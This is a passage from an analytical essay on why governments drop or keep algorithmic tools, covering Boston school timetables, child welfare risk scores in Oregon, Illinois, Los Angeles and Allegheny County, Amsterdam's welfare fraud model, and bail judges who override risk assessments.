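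The figures on race complicate this account. The share of white students starting between 8 and 9 would also have risen, from 39% to 54%, so white families as a group would not have lost good start times. The families who stood to lose were those who already had a convenient time or faced a very large change. A photograph is weak evidence of who objected, since the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, opposed the plan too.

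The NAACP argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and would struggle with a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* quotes one parent's estimate that after-school care for two children cost over $700 a month, a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line. The district's figures showed that each racial group would get an equal share of the good times, but that could be true even if, as the NAACP argued, a bad time would hurt some families much more than others.

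This instead supports the view that the optimiser had the wrong objective and the city had too little consent. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but Goodman writes that these consultations had not made clear how much individual start times would move, and that families had no chance to try out the model. The district also ran a survey of preferred start times, but such a survey cannot measure how much a family would mind a sudden change.

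The team could have limited the changes. Ito says that extra constraints could have ruled out extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30. Wu wanted no school to move by more than an hour from one year to the next, which would have meant smaller changes at up to half of the affected schools. Goodman suggests running the model again with more weight on stability, but accepts that this would have made the timetable less equal. It would probably also have saved less money.

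The protest in Boston looks more like a dispute about policy than algorithm aversion. The district kept the same team's bus routes, which cut the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and, according to The Regulatory Review, saved $3 million to $5 million a year by removing nearly 50 routes. Unlike the timetable, the routing program did not affect when anyone's school day began. Dropping the whole plan so quickly still had a downside, because it left the old start times in place, including the early ones for teenagers.

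### Oregon's child abuse hotline

From 2018, hotline workers in Oregon saw a risk score when they decided whether to send a report of child abuse or neglect for investigation. The score, which workers could ignore, estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care or face another investigation in future. Oregon took the idea from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose tool used health, jail and probation records, among others. Oregon used only its own child welfare data and added a "fairness correction" meant to offset racial bias in those data.

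In April 2022 the Associated Press reported research showing that the Allegheny tool had at first flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. On 19 May, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff it would stop using its own tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) quotes an email from the deputy director that mentions "extensive analysis" and a commitment to equity. The department did not publish the analysis with the announcement, and its spokesman would not discuss any racial disparities behind the decision.

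Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, use Oregon as an example of how press coverage can help to bring down a system. They say the decision came two weeks after the story, but the story ran in April and the email is dated 19 May, so the gap was at least 19 days. The state denied any connection. Its spokesman told Willamette Week (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*) that the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process to improve "equity, accuracy and consistency", and that biased results were not the reason for dropping the score.

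These explanations are compatible. Concern about equity may have led the department to choose a new process in 2021, and it may have dropped the score because the new process didn't use it. Months before the announcement, the department had also paused another algorithm, which helped decide when foster children could go home, because its data were inadequate. So it had doubts about its models before the April story, though the story may still have affected when it acted or how it explained the decision.

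The replacement, Structured Decision Making, is a less automated method that many other child welfare agencies use. According to the spokesman, it relies on information about the particular family, so it could not incorporate a score calculated from aggregate data. That does not explain why workers could not look at both the score and the new assessment, although a department might reasonably want to avoid giving its staff two conflicting answers.

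Neither news report gives an error rate for the old score or for its replacement. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had questioned the tool, said decisions about families were too important for "untested algorithms", but a less automated method needs testing too. The findings from Pennsylvania cannot stand in for the missing error rates, because Oregon used different data and had corrected for race. Even if Oregon's score flagged Black children more often, judging the change would require knowing whether the racial gap was wider with the score than without it, and how many children in danger each method missed. The public evidence does not show whether Oregon dropped a useful tool or a bad one.

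### Child welfare tools in Illinois and Los Angeles

Illinois had a stronger case for dropping its tool, Rapid Safety Feedback. The tool was central to reforms that a new head of the state's Department of Children and Family Services promised in 2015 after a series of child deaths. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology searched the department's electronic files and gave each child reported to the hotline a score from 1 to 100. According to the department, the score rated the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years (Jackson and Marx, 2017, *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*).

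In December 2017 the department's next director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". According to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’*, the tool had given 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious harm but had failed to flag some children who did die. If the 90% figure had been accurate, about 3,700 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered severe injuries within two years.

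Eckerd Connects replied that the score was a measure of how closely a case resembled past cases of death or severe abuse, not a probability, and that the wording on the state's computer system had been confusing. The company also blamed errors in the state's data and pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the 150,000 or more cases it had analysed.

Scores can rank cases well even when the probabilities attached to them are wrong, as in Flint. But Walker complained that the Illinois tool had missed the worst cases, which is a failure of ranking too. If the state's bad data caused those misses, the company's method may have been sound, but the scores caseworkers received were still unreliable. The published figures do not include how many deaths the tool missed or caught, so they cannot show whether caseworkers did any better without it.

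Walker also had reasons besides accuracy to end the programme. In July 2017, two state inspectors reported that the department had mismanaged the deal by treating it as a grant when it was a contract awarded without competition, according to a Chicago Tribune passage quoted by a reader in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). After the programme ended, the department looked for better ways to link its investigations and considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations, according to the Associated Press (2017).

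Los Angeles County stopped earlier, while still testing AURA, a tool the software company SAS had built to find the children at greatest risk. The tests began in 2014, and the county dropped the tool three years later because it produced thousands of false positives, according to StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children*. The best-known figure, from NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group that opposes such tools, is that AURA was wrong 95% of the time when it predicted that something terrible would happen to a child.

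NCCPR's *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) calls that figure a "95 percent false positive rate", but it is the share of flags that were wrong. The term normally means the share of safe children who were flagged. Suppose a hotline receives reports on 10,000 children, 50 of whom go on to suffer severe harm. If a tool flags 500 children, including 25 of those 50, then 95% of its flags are wrong. But the flagged children are ten times as likely to suffer severe harm as the average reported child, and the tool wrongly flags only 475 of the 9,950 safe children, or just under 5%.

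Such a tool could be valuable if a flag leads an experienced worker to reread the file, and dreadful if it leads to the child's removal. Its value also depends on whether hotline workers would find more of the 50 children without it. The 95% figure alone therefore does not show that AURA was worse than existing practice. It was still a good reason for caution, because a county should have evidence that a tool helps before using it on families.

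Los Angeles later tried another predictive risk model. Assessing its own programme, the Los Angeles County DCFS (2024) announced "significant improvements in child safety" from the model, which was then in the fourth year of a pilot at three offices.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's decision is the best documented of these, because the city gave journalists its model and ran their tests on its data. Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

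The city took great care with the model. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was also a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to remove some variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

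Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on recent applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality. A wrong flag is one on an application that did not need investigating.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
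| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. The model's burden on non-Dutch applicants was about 30% higher by that measure. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. These rates are open to doubt, because the city admitted that deciding which cases needed investigation was partly subjective.

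The city's data team then gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But when the city used it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias also reversed, so that the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man.

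The selective labels problem probably explains the excess investigations, though the new bias was harder to explain. The city could train the model only on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were judged to need investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the cut-off for flagging too low and could easily have raised it.

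Some of that bias may have been due to chance. For example, if men and women applied in equal numbers and the model wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22% difference would mean about 110 women and 90 men. A gap at least that large would arise roughly one time in six even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

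The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' check. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes an employee checking the model's verdict. If the model replaced the caseworkers, the city could only compare the model's results with the caseworkers' usual results, a weaker test than having both judge the same applications.

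In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups the model had treated worse in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

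The complaint is fair, but the model had no clear advantage in accuracy to offset its bias, and it sent more people to investigators. Amsterdam abandoned a system that it might have improved but that was not yet performing well. Going back to caseworkers would be easier to defend if the city had also tried to correct their bias. It has postponed a promised report on the subject several times.

Harry Bodaar, Amsterdam's welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. Dutch researchers and campaigners were still arguing in 2026 about whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. The researcher Hilde Weerts called this "a difficult question" in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*.

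### Surveys of cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, and their concerns about privacy, fairness or bias in 13. Criticism or protest by campaigners contributed to 26 cases, critical media investigations to 24, and legal action to 19. Most cases had more than one cause, with an average of about 2.4.

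Officials doubted effectiveness more than twice as often as they raised fairness, although outside critics often raised fairness too. The count reflects officials' concerns, however, and an official can doubt a system that works. It also covers more than abandoned systems, since in 18 of the 61 cases the authorities acted pre-emptively, mostly by banning facial recognition. Only 31 systems were already in use, and 18 of those ended after a government review or a legal challenge.

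Johnson and colleagues studied the order of events in 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended in abandonment. Typically the public discovers a system or the harm it does, and critics then gather and publicise evidence. The owner responds, perhaps by denying the problem, and then decides whether to repair the system, drop it or carry on. If the owner drops it, people may still seek redress for past decisions. The stages can repeat, and some cases skip stages. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, but few explained their reasons in public.

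Both studies also found governments that kept bad systems for too long. Australia's automated debt scheme, known as robodebt, wrongly pursued thousands of people and ran for nearly four years despite reviews and legal challenges. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on a case against an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care. A government that readily drops a good system under pressure may therefore still be slow to drop a harmful one, especially if the people harmed have little influence.

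Neither study can show how often governments discard systems that work. Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm, and they drew many of their cases from databases of harmful incidents. Flint's decision in 2018 would not fit that definition. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with plenty of public documents, so 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed. Redden and colleagues relied on experts' suggestions and keyword searches, and warn that their list may be incomplete. If an agency drops a good model because its budget runs out or a new manager dislikes it, there may be no protest or lawsuit for researchers to find. Most governments do not publish a full list of their systems, so nobody knows how many were at risk of being dropped.

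Case reports rarely show what would have happened if the system had stayed in use. Boston never tried the new timetable, so nobody knows how families would have adapted or whether teenagers would have slept more. Illinois could have learned more by tracking the 4,100 children with the highest scores and comparing them with lower-scoring children. Oregon could have kept calculating its old score without showing it to workers, then checked whether it identified children whom the new process missed. Some uncertainty would remain, because an investigation can prevent the harm that the score predicted.

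## Child abuse hotline workers and the Allegheny risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, still uses the tool that inspired the one Oregon dropped. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child abuse hotline have seen a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate, and they have gone against it thousands of times. The county gave several groups of researchers access to its records. They have compared the workers' decisions with those based on the score alone, compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and studied a period when a fault made the software display wrong scores.

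### How a report gets a score

The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, such as bodily injury. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, staff decide whether to send them on for investigation ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). An investigation burdens a family and is sometimes traumatic, but wrongly screening out a report can lead to a child's death.

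The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to help with this choice. As Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, a neglect report goes through four steps:

1. A call screener takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's linked records, which cover child welfare, courts, jail and other public services.
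2. The screener runs the tool. A statistical model uses the same records to give each child in the household a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), and the screener sees only the highest.
3. If that score is above 17, the default is to investigate.
4. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override the default.

The investigator who then visits the home works in a different office and never sees the score.

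### The dispute over the prediction target

The score estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Until November 2018, a second model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out, and workers saw whichever score was higher. The county's official web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the target more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Many of the workers' objections are about the difference between removal and harm, which overlap but are not the same.

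Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Some said that courts often place children in care for reasons other than abuse, such as when a teenager refuses to live with a parent. Others said that removal is the wrong response for many families with real safety problems. One screener pointed out that the investigation itself raises the chance of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The model therefore partly predicts what the agency and the courts will do, much as a model of rearrest partly predicts police activity. The county also finds out whether an investigation would lead to removal only if it investigates, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

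The workers liked the second model even less. A repeat report may concern something different from the first, and some people use the hotline to retaliate against each other. The developers also saw problems with predicting repeat reports and dropped that target in the 2018 version.

Critics also object to the data. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an investigation published shortly before Oregon's withdrawal, quotes Bruce Noel, the manager of the county's call screeners. He accepted that people who rely on public services would get higher scores than "white middle class folks" who have less contact with those services. For example, the county has no record of a family paying for a private therapist. But the county says that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The 2018 version stopped using data on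 benefits.

Removal is still a defensible target, because courts order it when they see imminent and unresolved danger. The developers chose a two-year horizon because they expected workers to concentrate on immediate safety and wanted the score to draw their attention to longer-term risk. They later found that children with higher scores also had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries, so the score contains some information about harm, even if removal is a poor measure of it.

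### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For more than two years, the software sometimes displayed the wrong score because the database queries supplying the model returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those that correct data would have produced. Most of the errors were small, but there were enough to test whether workers simply followed the score they saw.

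Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. When workers screened in a report that the software had scored too low, the county provided services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

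This is good evidence against automation bias. It is weaker evidence that people can tell when a score is wrong, because a worker who never looked at the score would produce the same pattern. The correct score summarizes records that the worker can read, so anyone who judges a case from those records will tend to agree with it more than with a faulty one.

The workers had not ignored the tool completely, though. Some reports had a correct score high enough for what was then called a mandatory screen-in, which only a supervisor could override. Workers screened in 58% of these reports before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. Oddly, they screened them in about as often when the fault had hidden the mandatory flag as when the flag appeared. In a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova offer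 two explanations. Most of the affected reports still displayed a fairly high score, and the tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to a family's history in general.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the very top of the scale, they screened in over-scored reports about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in 66% of all reports that showed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that showed one by mistake. The difference may reflect a partial correction, but Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. In their regression, which adjusts for the type of allegation, the month and the worker, mistaken flags instead seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations led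 to services less often. That result is also uncertain because there were so few cases.

The fault also depended partly on the family's characteristics, so under-scored reports may have differed from others in ways that workers noticed but no version of the score reflected.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still open the original records, where the information was correct. They also wondered whether the workers did well only because they had learned the job before there was a score to rely on. Lingwei Cheng (not the Hao-Fei Cheng who led the interview study) and Chouldechova could test this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), with data on 76 call screeners. Of these, 11 were long-serving staff from before the tool, 16 had joined after it, and 49 were temporary.

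When the displayed score was too low, all three groups compensated to about the same extent. For reports without a mandatory flag, each group was about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in an under-scored report than a correctly scored one with the same displayed score. Workers evidently did not need prior experience working without the tool to compensate for these errors.

Experience did affect other aspects of screening. At a typical score of 13, newer staff were about six percentage points less likely than long-serving staff to screen in a similar report. They also followed the score slightly more closely, with each extra point raising the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for long-serving staff. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of actual maltreatment, so they could not say which group decided better. Supervisors also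 told them that experienced screeners sometimes got the more complex cases, which might explain part of the difference.

The fault lasted until February 2019, and the call screeners were unaware of it throughout. Their good decisions on individual reports protected some children but did not lead anyone to discover the broken queries.

### Workers compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues examined what would have happened to neglect reports from August 2016 to May 2018 if the county had removed the workers from the decision and investigated every child with a corrected score of 15 or more. This rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers' actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points.

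| Share of children in neglect reports | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would have screened in | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Workers screened out, against the rule | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Workers screened in, against the rule | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Workers actually screened in | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(The 19.5% follows from the paper's totals. One passage gives 29.5% instead, which seems to be the share of white children whom both the rule and the workers screened out.)

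The size of the score's racial gap depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15, where the tool's display changes from medium to high risk, gives roughly the right number of investigations but nearly the largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. The workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off in that range. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, using displayed scores and holding the overall number of investigations fixed, and put the gap at 15 points for the score alone and 9 for the workers.

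When the rule gave the same answer for a Black child and a white child, workers were slightly more likely to investigate the Black child. Of the children the rule would have investigated, workers screened out 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children. Of the children the rule would not have investigated, workers screened in 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children.

The gap shrank mainly because the workers followed the score only loosely. Deciding every report by coin toss would have closed the gap completely, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that the overrides were good. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that workers responded to the score similarly regardless of the child's race, and that the gap narrowed because they used other information.

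The interviews give some idea of what that other information was. One report scored 20 because the family had a long history with public services, but a caseworker wanted to screen it out because the child was already in custody and there was no point in investigating the home. This is nearly a pure case of Meehl's broken leg. Another report scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because it combined an allegation of drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems. The worker said one or two of these facts alone would not have been enough.

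Some workers also deliberately adjusted for bias in who gets reported. One caseworker said that many reports about Black families were "bogus". Others said they never considered race, and a supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". These conversations took place in 2021, three years after the decisions in the data, so they provide only possible explanations for those decisions.

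By one measure, the workers were less accurate than the rule. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By that standard, the rule was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%. But the rule's accuracy differed by 13.5 percentage points between Black and white children, compared with 5.4 points for the workers.

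Both accuracy scores look very low partly because the measure counts an investigation as a mistake if no removal or new report followed, even if it got the family useful help. The measure also gives a needless investigation the same weight as missing a child at risk. Because of the selective labels problem, the true difference in accuracy could be larger or smaller than 4.5 points.

### Workers with and without the tool

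The county never proposed to let the score decide alone, and its officials called the comparison hypothetical. For a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, it is more useful to compare workers who have it with workers who do not. Rittenhouse and colleagues did this using 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Afterward, the gap fell by 3.3 percentage points.

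| Gap between Black and white screen-in rates, in percentage points | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | about 7.6 | no estimate |

(The middle row compares Black children with all others, and the studies cover different years.)

Both main findings can be true because the papers compare different pairs of columns. Cheng and colleagues compare the middle column with the last and credit workers with reducing the tool's disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the middle column with the first and credit the tool with reducing the workers' disparities.

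Adding a score with a 20-point racial gap could shrink the workers' 11-point gap because it reduced unequal treatment of children with the same score. If a county let the score decide every case, it would treat those children alike, and the whole gap would come from more Black children having high scores. Workers without the tool were about six points more likely to investigate when a child was Black, even among reports with the same score and similar allegations. The tool's default pushed them to investigate nearly everyone with a very high score, including white children whom they might otherwise have screened out. Among reports scoring 18 or more, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%.

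Removals are the more serious outcome. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a court removing the child within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.7 points, or 48%. They used abuse allegations as a control group because the county investigates all of them regardless of score. If something other than the tool had been narrowing the gap across all reports, the gap should have narrowed for abuse allegations too.

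That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 3.5 points, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A simpler before-and-after comparison, without the control group, gives 1.9 points with more statistical certainty, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that nothing else changed.

The county also revised its rules on preliminary home visits at about the same time, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned from Stanford University. Staff had been required to visit any household with a child under seven before making a decision, and the revision lowered that age to four. The control group cannot rule out an effect from this, because abuse allegations go straight to investigation. The change would bias the results only if it affected Black and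 white families differently, which is possible but not obvious.

The narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer Black children went into care. The figures are consistent with the tool leading workers to investigate more white children who were at high risk of removal. Whether that is progress depends on whether those children needed help. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that they did, because decisions improved for both races. Cases where staff screened out a report but a child entered foster care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of all reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% in both groups.

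The Stanford evaluation was less favorable. It found that investigations more often led to further action or a new report after the county introduced the tool, but this improvement faded over time, and faster for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. The two studies also differ on whether the tool made workers more consistent. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners once they had the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in the consistency of 11 screeners' decisions, though their sample may have been too small to detect one.

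Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 paper with a third researcher, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose all this, and other researchers can apply for the data, but an independent replication would be valuable, especially because earlier analyses did not find the same effect. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that an unpublished analysis by the developers had found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations, and Fogliato and colleagues found no effect either. The 2026 estimate draws on more years of data, which makes a modest effect easier to detect, but even in that data the overall gap in investigations widened again over time, and only the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

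### Whether a less accurate override is a mistake

The workers said they were not trying to predict removals and new reports, so their lower accuracy at predicting them is not plainly a failure. Cheng and colleagues watched them ask whether there was food in the fridge, whether the child had been left alone, and whether a parent was using drugs. These questions are about the child's immediate safety, while the score predicts outcomes over two years. On this view, the workers' overrides are another instance of the omitted payoff problem, because the score outperforms them at a task they were not attempting.

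The measure can go wrong, as in the case of the caseworker who wanted to screen out the report about the child in custody. If somebody had reported the same family again within two months, the measure would have counted that decision as an error, even though an investigation would still have been pointless.

But a different aim can also become an excuse for ordinary mistakes. Any worker who does worse than the score can say that they were looking at something else, and no accuracy figure could prove them wrong. An outcome closer to the workers' own concerns provides one check. If staff screen out a report and a court removes the child within six months, they probably missed a danger that was present or not far off. Such cases fell after the tool was introduced, and the fall came from the reports with the highest scores, where the default made screening out harder. This suggests that some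 earlier decisions to screen out high-scoring reports were mistakes even by the workers' own standard. The evidence is not conclusive, because the agency and the courts still decide on removals, and their decisions may be biased. Injuries would be a better test, and a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere has measured them.

Overrides meant to offset racial bias are harder to judge. If the records exaggerate the danger to Black children because people report their families more readily, a worker who discounts a high score may be more accurate about real harm but look less accurate about removals. If the scores reflect a real difference in danger, perhaps because of poverty, the same override leaves a child at greater risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care if left at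 home. Workers were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points more likely afterwards. This implies that the workers' own decisions contributed to the disparity, but the comparison again uses foster care to measure danger.

Under the original rules, supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory flag. The county could apply Meehl's test for clinicians by sorting those overrides by reason and checking what happened to the children. If supervisors overrode flags because the children were already safe, few of those children should later be injured, however many are reported again. If they were harmed as often as other children with the same score, that reason would not justify an override.

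### The county's current rules

Allegheny County says the tool is meant "to support, not replace, professional judgment". Staff consider the score together with their own experience when they choose between a formal investigation, an offer of services and a less intrusive form of help. In 2022 Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the county would never use the tool on its own. The county did not let families see their scores at that time, partly because Dalton worried that showing them would discourage people from seeking services.

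The defaults have changed since 2016. In the most recent version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, a report with a score above 17 and at least one child aged 16 or under triggers a "high risk protocol". The screener sees this label instead of the score, and a supervisor must approve any decision to screen the report out. Since October 2019, a report with a score of 12 or less and no child aged six or under has triggered a "low risk protocol", which recommends screening out, though staff can still investigate the family without special approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and the county sets no default.

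## Judges who depart from risk assessments

Call screeners in Allegheny County could reasonably say that they were not trying to predict the same thing as the score, but bail judges have less room for that defence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges are legally required to consider only how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better.

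### Bail decisions in one American city

The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Both scores came from adding up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The report recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

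The report also contained facts that the scores left out, including a description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Judges usually made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They could override the recommendation for any reason.

Judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. (Setting a bail that the defendant could not pay counts as detention.) But the recommendation did influence them. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

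### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge who releases many high-scoring defendants may disagree with the scores, or may accept them but tolerate more risk. To separate these explanations, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off for each judge so that it would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. If the judge differs from the algorithm only in risk tolerance, the defendants released by each will have the same misconduct rate. Any remaining difference comes from whom the judge chose to release.

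Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80 of them. The algorithm's 80 would be those with the lowest scores.

| Defendants | Number | How many would miss court or face a new arrest if free |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 9 |
| Judge releases, algorithm would detain | 10 | 3 |
| Judge detains, algorithm would release | 10 | 1 (nobody observes this) |
| Judge and algorithm both detain | 10 | 1 (nobody observes this) |

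The judge's 80 releases lead to 12 cases of misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm's 80 would have led to 10, or 12.5%. Both would release the same 70 people, so the whole difference comes from the 20 on whom they disagree. Releasing 80 people at random would also have led to fewer cases than the judge's decisions, since 14 of the 100 would commit misconduct if released and a random 80 would include about 11 of them.

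The third row is missing from real court records because of the selective labels problem. To get round this, the researchers relied on how the court assigned cases. Judges worked in shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the outcomes of people released by lenient judges helped to show what would have happened to people detained by strict ones.

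The missing number in the example is the misconduct rate among the 80 lowest-scoring defendants if all of them were released. Suppose 13.4% of those released commit misconduct under judges who release 85% of such defendants, and 12.8% do under judges who release 95%. A straight line through those points reaches 12.5% at full release, or 10 of the 80 defendants. Angelova and colleagues drew lines like this through the results of all 62 judges, for a series of cut-offs.

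Extending a line beyond the data is always risky, but the line did not have to go far at the lower scores, where at least one judge usually released everybody. Without the near-random assignment, the records would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the people in jail.

### How the judges did

The judges' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and this estimate is fairly secure because its standard error is six points. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a random draw, but with a standard error of 14 points the true share could be less than half.

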